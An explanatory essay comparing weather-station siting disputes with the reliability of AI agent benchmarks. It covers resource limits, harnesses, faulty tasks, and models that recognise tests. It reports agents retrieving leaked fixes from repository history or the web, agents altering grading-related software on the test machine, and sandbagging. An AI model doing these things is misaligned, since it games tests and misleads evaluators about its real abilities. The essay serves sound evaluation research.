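WMO joined the dispute on 18 September 2025. In *WMO Statement on UK Met Office Observations*, its Secretary-General, Saulo (2025), said that a siting class "is not an indication of the station quality". The class describes how well a station can represent a region. Saulo added that climate scientists use established methods to reduce or remove the effects of changes at stations, such as urban growth, and expressed "utmost confidence" in the Met Office's data.

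This seems right about climate trends, for the reasons the American studies found. But Saulo also said that the class does not indicate a station's suitability for climate monitoring, which does not fit well with the scheme's own guidance. WMO advises climate researchers that the higher the class number, the more closely they should examine a station's details before deciding whether its data suit their purpose.

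Critics also accused the Met Office of inventing data for closed stations on a web page of 30-year averages for particular places. When a station has closed, the Met Office estimates its missing months from six stations whose past readings matched its own well, a method it published in 2005. This is a legitimate way to fill a gap, and the page explained that its figures came from the nearest or most similar station. But a reader who saw the name of a closed station might well have assumed that it was still open.

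The claim aired on television, and the Met Office complained to Ofcom, Britain's broadcasting regulator. Byline Times' *Ofcom Upholds Met Office Complaint Against Talk TV* (2026) reported in May that Ofcom had upheld the complaint because the programme had treated the Met Office unfairly. Ofcom said it was not ruling on whether the claims were accurate.

### Records from class 5 sites

By the summer of 2026 the dispute had moved on to individual stations and temperature records. In June, *New Welsh Temperature Record at Bute Park* (Watts Up With That?, 2026) objected to a record from a class 5 site, on the grounds that such sites can overestimate temperatures by as much as 5 °C. The WMO gives 5 °C as an upper limit, and the error can also make readings too low, as it did on afternoons beside the factory in Ávila.

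In July, Watts Up With That?'s *Met Office Say Class 5 Lingwood Meets International Standards!* (2026) attacked the Met Office for defending another site. Part of this disagreement is over what "meets international standards" means. It could mean that someone has inspected the station and classified it correctly, or that the station's surroundings are close to what WMO recommends. Most readers would probably assume the second, but a class 5 station can meet the standard only in the first sense.

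In September, Watts Up With That?'s *Met Office Admit Kew Is A Class 5 Junk Site* (2026) called for the Met Office to withdraw a record set at Kew. It repeated the false claim that WMO's rules exclude class 5 sites. But the critics' concern about siting is strongest for records. A trend uses thousands of readings from many stations, whereas a record depends on one reading at one place, and the margin may be only a few tenths of a degree. Even a steady warm bias, which is harmless to the trend, could decide which station holds the record.

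The Met Office checks record readings more carefully than ordinary ones. The Met Office's *How the land surface observations network enhances understanding of weather and climate* explains that a new national record becomes official only after staff have inspected the site and tested the equipment. According to the Met Office's *Observations critical for weather and climate*, staff also compare the reading with those from neighbouring sites and can reject it.

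These checks should catch a faulty thermometer or an error of several degrees. They are less likely to catch half a degree of extra warmth from a nearby wall, because temperatures a few kilometres apart can easily differ by that much on a hot afternoon. An inspector who arrives a week later cannot measure how much the wall raised the reading on the day of the record. Running a second thermometer on nearby open ground for a summer would give a much better estimate of the wall's effect.

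## Computing limits and agent software in coding tests

AI evaluators can give the same model the same tasks again and change only the machine or the software around it. This is much like replaying a record-breaking afternoon with the thermometer moved away from the nearest wall, which nobody can do. Several groups repeated evaluations this way in 2026 and found that changing either the machine or the software can shift a score by more than the gap between leading models, though often it doesn't.

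### Six resource settings on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic found the problem while running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of hard tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's scores did not match the benchmark's public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of faults in the test machines, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic, in the experiment it published in February 2026, ran every task under six settings, from the recommended amount (1×) to no cap, using the same Claude model and harness each time.

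| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5.8% | – |
| 3× | 2.1% | up to about 2 points higher, not significant (*p* = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Infrastructure errors fell at every step, but the score changed no more than chance would explain between 1× and 3×. It rose clearly only above 3×.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

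The errors came from how Anthropic's system enforced the recommendations. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off workspace on a shared machine. Anthropic ran its containers with Kubernetes, whose manual, *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, describes two settings. The request is the amount of resources set aside for a container, which Kubernetes uses to choose a machine with enough room. The limit is the most the container may use.

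Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. A container that briefly exceeded its memory limit was killed, even if the machine had plenty of spare memory. The official leaderboard runs on a service that lets containers briefly exceed the limit.

Short spikes in memory use are normal for coding agents. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded memory use every second while an agent worked on 111 software problems with one model and on 33 of the same problems with another. The agent's own software used a steady 185 MB. Running tests or installing packages pushed the total far higher, typically for a second or two. In the most extreme case, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged only 264 MB.

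A 2 GB limit would have killed that run, although it needed far less than 2 GB almost all the time. A 6 GB limit would have let it finish. Memory can also build up when an agent repeats the same test, so a limit that is ample for the first try may be too low for the fifth. An agent that is killed loses everything it has worked out so far, whereas many ordinary programs can restart.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run that the machine has killed. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and loses 6 to infrastructure errors. Counting the 6 as failures gives 50%. Leaving them out gives 50/94, or 53%, so the choice changes the score by three points. The higher figure isn't necessarily fairer. Anthropic found that most of the runs killed at 1× would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the memory limit while trying an approach that wasn't going to work.

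### When extra memory changes the test

This explains why the score hardly moved between 1× and 3×. The extra memory rescued 3.7% of attempts from being killed, but few of those attempts went on to succeed. It removed a fault in the equipment without making the tasks noticeably easier. (A true gain of a point or two could still be hidden in the noise.)

Above 3×, fewer infrastructure errors no longer explain the whole rise in score. These errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt that avoided an error had succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain would have to come from attempts that had not been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages, start memory-intensive programs and run test suites that they couldn't have run before. The gains were especially clear on a few demanding tasks, such as building a C compiler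 from source.

Terminal-Bench also includes bn-fit-modify, the data-analysis problem in which, under a tight limit, some models run out of memory while installing packages and others manage by writing the mathematics themselves. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by links that show which ones influence which.

One hypothetical model always installs the packages and solves 90% of such problems if the installation works. Another always writes its own mathematics and solves 60%. Under a tight limit, the installation fails, so the first model scores 0% and the second 60%. Under a generous limit, the first scores 90% and the second still scores 60%. Both rankings are valid, because the tight limit tests whether a model can work with few resources and the generous one tests whether it can make good use of a powerful machine. Anthropic considers both worth testing,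 but a score published without the limit doesn't show which one the evaluator tested.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers seem to agree that resources are part of the test. When they changed the resources for some tasks and removed other tasks, they went from version 3 to 4.0 instead of 3.1 because they judged that new scores could no longer be compared with older ones.

Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models, though its size varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models. It also ran the experiment on SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory. With 227 problems and ten attempts at each, the score rose steadily with memory but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline memory. Anthropic's staff have also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, possibly because the service that runs the model slows down when it is busy, but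 they have not measured this.

### Scatter between identical runs

A difference of 1.54 points is hard to interpret unless we know how much scores vary when the same setup is run again. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this with their 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, running every combination of model, harness and randomness setting ten times on all 500 problems. The standard deviation between identical runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5.

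Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at temperature zero it should always choose the most likely next token, making every run the same. Runs can still differ because tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which token is ranked most likely. These differences arise partly because a server processes many requests together and the mix varies. One model's scores at temperature zero ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

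A single different token can change whether a coding agent passes a test. Qwen3-32B attempted the same repair twice at temperature zero, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverge within the first 1% of their length, so in a long task an early difference has many later steps in which to grow.

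Setting the sampling temperature to zero can also bias scores without reducing their scatter. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point in both cases.

The way to reduce scatter is to average more runs. If *σ* is the standard deviation between runs and *δ* is the true difference between two agents, the number of runs that each agent needs is

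*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *σ* at 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs of the whole benchmark, a 2-point difference takes 9, and a 1-point difference takes 36, but most published scores come from a single run.

Anthropic's SWE-bench result looks fairly weak by this standard. It used fewer than half of the 500 problems, which would raise the scatter of one run to about 2.2 points. Averaging ten runs at each memory setting would leave a standard error of about 1 point on the difference, so the 1.54-point gain could be due to chance. However, the models differ, so Anthropic's scores may scatter less, and the steady rise at each step is evidence of a real effect. The evidence for the 6-point gain on Terminal-Bench is much stronger.

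### Why every agent needs a harness

An evaluator can imagine a machine with unlimited memory, but an agent can't exist without a harness, because a model on its own only turns text into more text. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides the harness's work into six parts. The harness determines what the model sees, how much of the history is kept, when to continue or stop, which actions are possible, where files and notes are stored, and how results are checked.

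Bjarnason and colleagues were studying scatter, but their data also show how much a harness can matter. At the recommended temperatures, with each figure an average of ten runs, two of their models scored as follows:

| Model | In nano-agent | In R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Someone who used only R2E-Gym would conclude that the models were equally good at repairing software, but with only nano-agent they would conclude that Devstral-2 was twice as good. Run-to-run scatter of one or two points is too small to explain the difference. DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it inside R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there, but that doesn't explain why Devstral-2 lost nearly 29 points.

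### Swapping harnesses between models

Researchers crossed models with harnesses on a larger scale in late 2026. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. They also tested Claude and GPT in the coding products sold by their own makers, Claude Code and Codex. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two strongest models solved these numbers:

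| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude by 8 points |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT by 13 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT by 17 points |
| PI | 19 | 38 | GPT by 30 points |

Li and colleagues present this as a reversal of the ranking, but each task counted only once and they did not measure scatter. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of each lead is about 9 points, so Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. GPT's 30-point lead in PI is much too large to be chance. It is safer to conclude that the size of the gap depends heavily on the harness, and that Claude may or may not really be ahead in OpenHands.

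Judging from the logs, one reason may be that PI lets a command run forever unless the model sets a time limit. GPT-6 Astra set one on more than half of its commands, but other models often didn't, and 34 PI runs on two of the benchmarks got stuck on a command that never finished. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move text in a picture, and it started an image editor without telling it to quit. In PI, the editor waited for input until the 40 minutes ran out, and Kimi scored zero. When Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, it got a time-out message after five minutes, worked out what had gone wrong, checked that the picture was already correct and passed.

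OpenHands has a different safeguard, which stops a run if the agent keeps repeating the same failed action. It stopped 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command with a piece missing. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate commands for writing and editing. So a safeguard that keeps one model from wasting hours can end another model's run over a formatting mistake.

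In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did repeat their runs, making four attempts at each task. They tested four models in four harnesses on up to six benchmarks, with the same resource limits for every harness. On 45 SWE-bench problems, MiniMax M3 averaged 62.8% in the OpenCode harness and 30.6% in Codex, while DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 32.2% in OpenCode and 36.1% in Codex. MiniMax therefore led by 31 points in OpenCode but trailed by 6 in Codex. As with Claude and GPT, the reversal depends on a small lead over a few dozen problems, but the change in the gap is very large.

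No harness was bad for everything. On a benchmark of long planning tasks, MiniMax scored 87% in Codex and 13% in Pi (Li and colleagues call it "PI").

The same study shows that a low error rate doesn't guarantee a good measurement. On a set of simulated office jobs lasting several days, all of Kimi K2.7's runs in Codex ended normally and submitted work the grader could read, but their average score was 12 out of 100. In OpenCode the average was 70, even though only 88% of runs ended normally.

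### A study that found little difference

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reached a less alarming conclusion by comparing each change of harness with a rerun in which nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a very simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest problems of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically flipped 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

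No harness led across the seven models, and on the hardest problems the harnesses' averages were within 1.5 points of each other. On a larger set of 445 problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points when averaged over four models. Liu and Han could rule out an average difference of more than about 1 point either way, and for single models they could usually rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

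Liu and Han's results also show how easily a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set. When Liu and Han ran everything again, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a significant difference by a standard test. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, with which OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, probably in part because OpenCode does not ask a model to continue when a reply hits the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. Replies in Claude Code also hit the limit, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue. Another exception was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest problems, where OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

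An earlier comparison, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), found a similar pattern. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but token use differed by a factor of up to 40. Liu and Han found cost differences ranging from under 10% to about fourfold, depending on the model. A fixed token budget would therefore hurt a harness that uses many tokens much more than one that uses few.

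The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Liu and Han tested three widely used coding harnesses, mostly on ordinary software repairs, and found mostly small differences, with a few large exceptions. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues covered a wider range of harnesses and tasks, so they had more chances to find a harness and model that work badly together. Large effects tend to appear when something specific, such as an error message, an edit command or the end of a long reply, fails to pass between the harness and the model.

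Some of the largest published differences may even come from poor installation. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference that mostly reflects how carefully the harness was installed.

### One harness for all, or the best for each

Evaluators disagree about which harness to use. Some use the same one for every model, so that only the model changes. This makes comparisons cheap and easy to repeat, and no company can raise its score by spending more on the software around its model. Others want to test each model in the harness that suits it best, because people use models inside finished products and because a poor harness can hide what a model can do. This matters most in safety testing, where underestimating a model can be dangerous.

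The research organisation METR takes the first approach, mostly using two general-purpose harnesses of its own to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The essay *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises this approach, arguing that much of the recent progress came from Claude Code and Codex and that METR should test models in those as well.

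*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared both products with METR's simple harness. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple harness in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, which is nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%, so Codex may have been worse, though the difference was not significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

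One likely reason is that these products are built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, even though no user was present. METR's test covers two models that are now old, but it shows that a popular harness isn't necessarily the best one for an unattended test.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches most directly in *From Evidence to Action*. They ran five models three times each on 656 cases, such as refunding a charge only after confirming that it was a duplicate. They tested each model both in the harness associated with its own family and in a simple harness shared by all.

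| Model | Own family's harness | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 66.0% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.4% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.0% | 57.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.7% | 41.0% |

Four models scored 2 to 6 points higher in their own harness than in the shared one, and GLM-5.2 scored 3 points lower. Claude and Qwen swapped places at the top, but they were only half a point apart in the shared harness. For these tasks, using only the shared harness would have understated most models' performance but ranked them in nearly the same order.

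A model's best harness is hard to find because it can change with the tasks and isn't always the maker's own product. In *EvoX*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did best in their makers' harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. (They work for the company that makes EvoX, a rival harness, which came first overall by 0.3 points.) But when Li and colleagues tested the same two models on a different mix of tasks, Codex was never the best harness for GPT-6 Astra. For four of their five models, the best harness changed from one benchmark to another.

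Picking the best score also introduces an upward bias. If five harnesses are equally good for a model and scores scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will be, on average, 1.7 points above the true value. A company that tries twenty harnesses will inflate its score more than one that tries two. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another, but that costs more.

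The choice of harness can decide the result. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT leads Claude by 30 points when every model runs in PI. When each model runs in its best harness, GPT scores 60% and Claude 57%, which is practically a tie. Averaged over the four shared harnesses, GPT leads by 13 points. I would trust the average most for comparing the two models, because one unlucky pairing affects it least, and the best-harness scores most for judging what each model can do. A single fixed harness seems the weakest basis for strong claims about either, unless a rerun in a second harness gives a similar gap.

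A thermometer needs a screen to measure air temperature in sunshine, and a model needs a harness to be tested as an agent, but both the screen and the harness affect the result. The Victorian meteorologists who wanted the same screen at every station had much the same reasons as evaluators who want one harness for every model. But a harness's effect depends on the model, much as a screen's error depends on the airflow, so using the same one everywhere does not remove its effect from comparisons. Meteorologists can now check a screen against a fan-ventilated thermometer, but AI evaluators have no equivalent reference harness.

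## Faulty tasks and reachable answers in test environments

Even when a model has plenty of memory and a suitable harness, a faulty task can make its score misleading. The score is too low if the grader rejects correct work, and too high if the grader accepts poor work or an answer has been left where the model can find it. In 2026, auditors found all of these faults in widely used coding benchmarks.

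### Two directions of error

Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject every correct solution. A model that can solve 80% of the tasks passes 56 of the other 70, so it scores 56%. A perfect model would score only 70%.

Now suppose that another 20 tasks have answers within reach, and that every model finds them. If *s* is the share of tasks that a model can truly solve, *f* the share that reject correct work and *g* the share that give away the answer, then

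score = (1 − *f* − *g*)*s* + *g*

The strong model now scores 0.5 × 80% + 20% = 60%. A weaker model that can solve 40% of tasks scores 0.5 × 40% + 20% = 40%, which is its true rate. The two faults cancel only for the weaker model, and the gap between the models shrinks from 40 points to 20. The opposite errors in American daily highs and lows also cancelled by chance.

Graders can also be too lenient without revealing the answer. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer work, gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route.

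### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers reported and fixed in open-source software. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and the grader runs the tests that came with the human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI checked them again for *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It chose the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

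- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but the original programmer had fixed three together and the tests covered them all.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

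These percentages apply only to problems that o3 found difficult. They amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If no model could fairly pass any of those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so it was bound to find mostly graders that were too strict. Other researchers reviewed one early agent's passing solutions in *SWE-Bench+* (2024) and discounted those that were wrong, incomplete or already given in the problem's text. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 22.4% to 10.0%.

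METR (2026) found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR doesn't take this as proof that the agents lacked the ability, since a human programmer would get comments and a chance to revise. But a test-based score of 60% doesn't mean that an agent produces usable work 60% of the time.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

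The leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, before a researcher made the final judgement. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share could be higher.

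Tests that are too strict, instructions that leave out a requirement, and instructions that mislead mainly cause a grader to reject correct work. The fourth kind of fault, tests that check too little, lets incomplete work pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

The real benchmark was less strict than the worked example, in which the faulty tasks reject every solution and no score can exceed 70%. Models had already scored 80.3% on the real benchmark, so they must have been passing some of its broken tasks. Some of those tasks had lenient tests, and others probably rejected only some of the correct solutions. A model can also pass an unfair test by copying the original fix, because the test was written for that fix.

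### Answers left within reach

Any benchmark built from past repairs is vulnerable because the answers already exist. Test builders return the code to its state before the repair, but the model's copy may still contain the project's later history, including the repair. Programmers often read a project's history to understand its code, so a model can come across the answer without setting out to cheat.

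Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, measured how much this matters on SWE-Bench Pro. They ran models five times with the later history present and compared the scores with those from cleaned copies. Internet access was off throughout. These are five of the models:

| Model | Later history present | Later history removed | Change in points |
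|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.6% | 57.5% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

Qwen3-Coder Next scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 until the researchers removed the history, after which it scored 7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from last of the five to third. The scores of most other models in the study barely changed. Much as with harnesses, giving every model the same environment did not make the comparison fair, because some models looked through the history more than others.

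The instructions also affect scores. Qwen3.6 27B scored 66.8% when Gupta and colleagues told it to consult the project's history before editing, compared with 49.7% on cleaned copies without that instruction. Many programmers would consider the instruction ordinary good advice.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found the same fault in a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The software that prepared the test machines had removed later history from the Python projects but not from the others. After the researchers removed it from the rest, none of the eight models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points. They ran each model only once in each condition, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

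Models with internet access can also find published fixes online. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain blocked access to both the repository history and the web on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 4.8's score at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's score fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The Composer result is unfavourable to Cursor, which sells the model and for which Jain was writing.

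An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts, or about 55% of all the tasks. But the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved most of those tasks by itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A leading model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked the site it had copied from.

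Counting the copied answers therefore exaggerates how much a model depended on them. Rerunning the test with the answers out of reach gives a better estimate, though some results also change by chance. Dan and colleagues cite another team's repair of the benchmark, after which 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Chance alone should produce roughly equal numbers of each, so most of the 186 probably depended on the leaks.

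Evaluators can't replace the rerun with a standard correction, because the measured loss varies between studies. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro, while Gupta and colleagues found that it lost 6.9. The two teams used different harnesses, and Jain notes that the size of the gap depends on the prompts.

### BrowseComp and the open web

Evaluators can disconnect a coding test from the internet, but not BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. For BrowseComp, they have to block individual sites that carry the questions and answers. Epoch AI points out that the web is so large that someone has to keep updating the list of blocked sites.

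In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after improving its method for detecting answers the model had reached by unintended routes. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the new method flagged 11 answers when several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions, and 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For a single agent, Anthropic simply marked three flagged answers as wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

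Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the multi-agent test, 5 of 11 flagged answers were correct on the second attempt, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after Anthropic marked nine answers as wrong.

Each question is worth about 0.08 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus's flagged answers as wrong, the score would have dropped by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24, so the method of correction affected the score more than the leaks did. These changes are far smaller than those on the coding benchmarks. The new scores may still be slightly too high, since the first detection method missed these cases and the second could have missed others.

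### Training on the test questions

A model may also know an answer before the test begins, because its training data included the problem and the published fix. Researchers call this contamination. Cleaning the test environment doesn't remove it, because a model can remember a fix even without internet access to look it up.

OpenAI looked for contamination as part of its audit of SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's text, for at least some problems.

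GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a particular new option that the problem never clearly asked for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this option. A better programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed those tests.

OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The surest remedy is to write new problems and keep them private, which costs much more than collecting old ones.

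Contamination is sometimes hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a security test in which a model used a secret key it apparently remembered from public software. The human reviewers could not decide whether this was a fault in the test or a fair use of public knowledge.

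### Why stronger models expose more faults

A strict grader does little harm to a weak model, which rarely produces correct work for it to reject. If 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, the effect on models of different ability is:

| Tasks the model can truly solve | Score | Points lost to the grader | Share of all failures caused by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 6 | 7% |
| 50% | 35% | 15 | 23% |
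| 80% | 56% | 24 | 55% |
| 95% | 66.5% | 28.5 | 85% |

The grader causes about one in 14 of the weakest model's failures and most of the strongest model's.

Stronger models can also be better at finding reachable answers. On the multi-language version of SWE-bench, Jain found that closing off the history and the web lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 0.3 points at its highest effort setting, but lowered Opus 4.7's by 4.3 points and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. GPT models had smaller gaps and did not show the same growth. An evaluator who had checked the environment with Opus 4.6 would have thought it sound. Weather sites need a review every five years because their surroundings change. A test environment can become unsuitable without changing, so it makes sense to inspect one whenever a clearly stronger model arrives.

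Dan and colleagues, mostly from Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, carried out the most thorough repair so far. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks that two audits had flagged. When they rewrote an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests. This is a much better check than confirming that the original fix passes and an empty one fails, because it shows that someone can pass without knowing the original fix.

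They repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, or 66% of the benchmark in total. For 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only files used in grading, so the 66% doesn't mean that OpenAI's estimate of 30% was far too low. Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the remaining 642 tasks, so we can no longer learn much about the best models from the repaired benchmark. One of the audits checked for unfair tasks among those that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 failed, which may have slightly biased the new version in favor of those two models.

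Blocking one way to get an answer can lead agents to another. Dan and colleagues found that some agents that could not download a fix altered supporting software on the test machine that the grader then relied on. The researchers now grade each solution on a fresh copy of the machine. Epoch AI removes the later history and blocks the network in its own runs, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar measures and warns that they may be incomplete.

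AI can help with the inspections, because a person can't read every transcript of a long test. Mohl and colleagues built scanners that search transcripts for four kinds of fault. In CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce published research, one task was to give the labels of two lines on a finished graph. The agent read the labels in the code that drew the graph and never ran the analysis.

The scanners still need human checks. When GPT-5.4 scanned transcripts for reachable answers, it caught 70% of those in which reviewers saw a clear fault but also flagged 16% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the clear cases of broken tools.

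Mohl and colleagues also worked out how many transcripts an inspector needs to read. Suppose that 5% of transcripts show a fault and that a human reviewer notices 80% of those. The reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a fault in each transcript, and a chance of 0.96⁷⁵, or about 5%, of finding none in 75. Seventy-five clean transcripts are therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. With a scanner that detects only half of the faults, the inspector would need about 120. Either result applies only to the model that produced the transcripts, so the inspector has to check a new set for each model.

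## Models that recognise they are being tested

A model can often tell a test from real work, even when the machine, the harness and the grader all function correctly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A test can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, just as a rain gauge disturbs the wind that carries rain towards it.

Recognising a test distorts behavioural evaluations most. A model that would cut corners in real use might follow the rules if it suspects it is being graded, or behave worse if it decides that nothing in the test is real. Ability scores can also be misleading, because a model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or use its knowledge of the test to get the answers, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

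### Clues in the scenario

A test of whether a model would report a crime might make it an email assistant at "Apex Corporation", with a mailbox of six messages, all neatly written and relevant. In one, the chief executive, John Smith, admits to hiding a deadly fault in a product. In another, an engineer mentions that the company will delete the model at five o'clock. A real mailbox would hold thousands of messages, mostly newsletters, meeting requests and discussions about parking.

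No single detail proves that this is a test, but weak clues add up quickly. If the clues are independent, then

odds of a test after the clues = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

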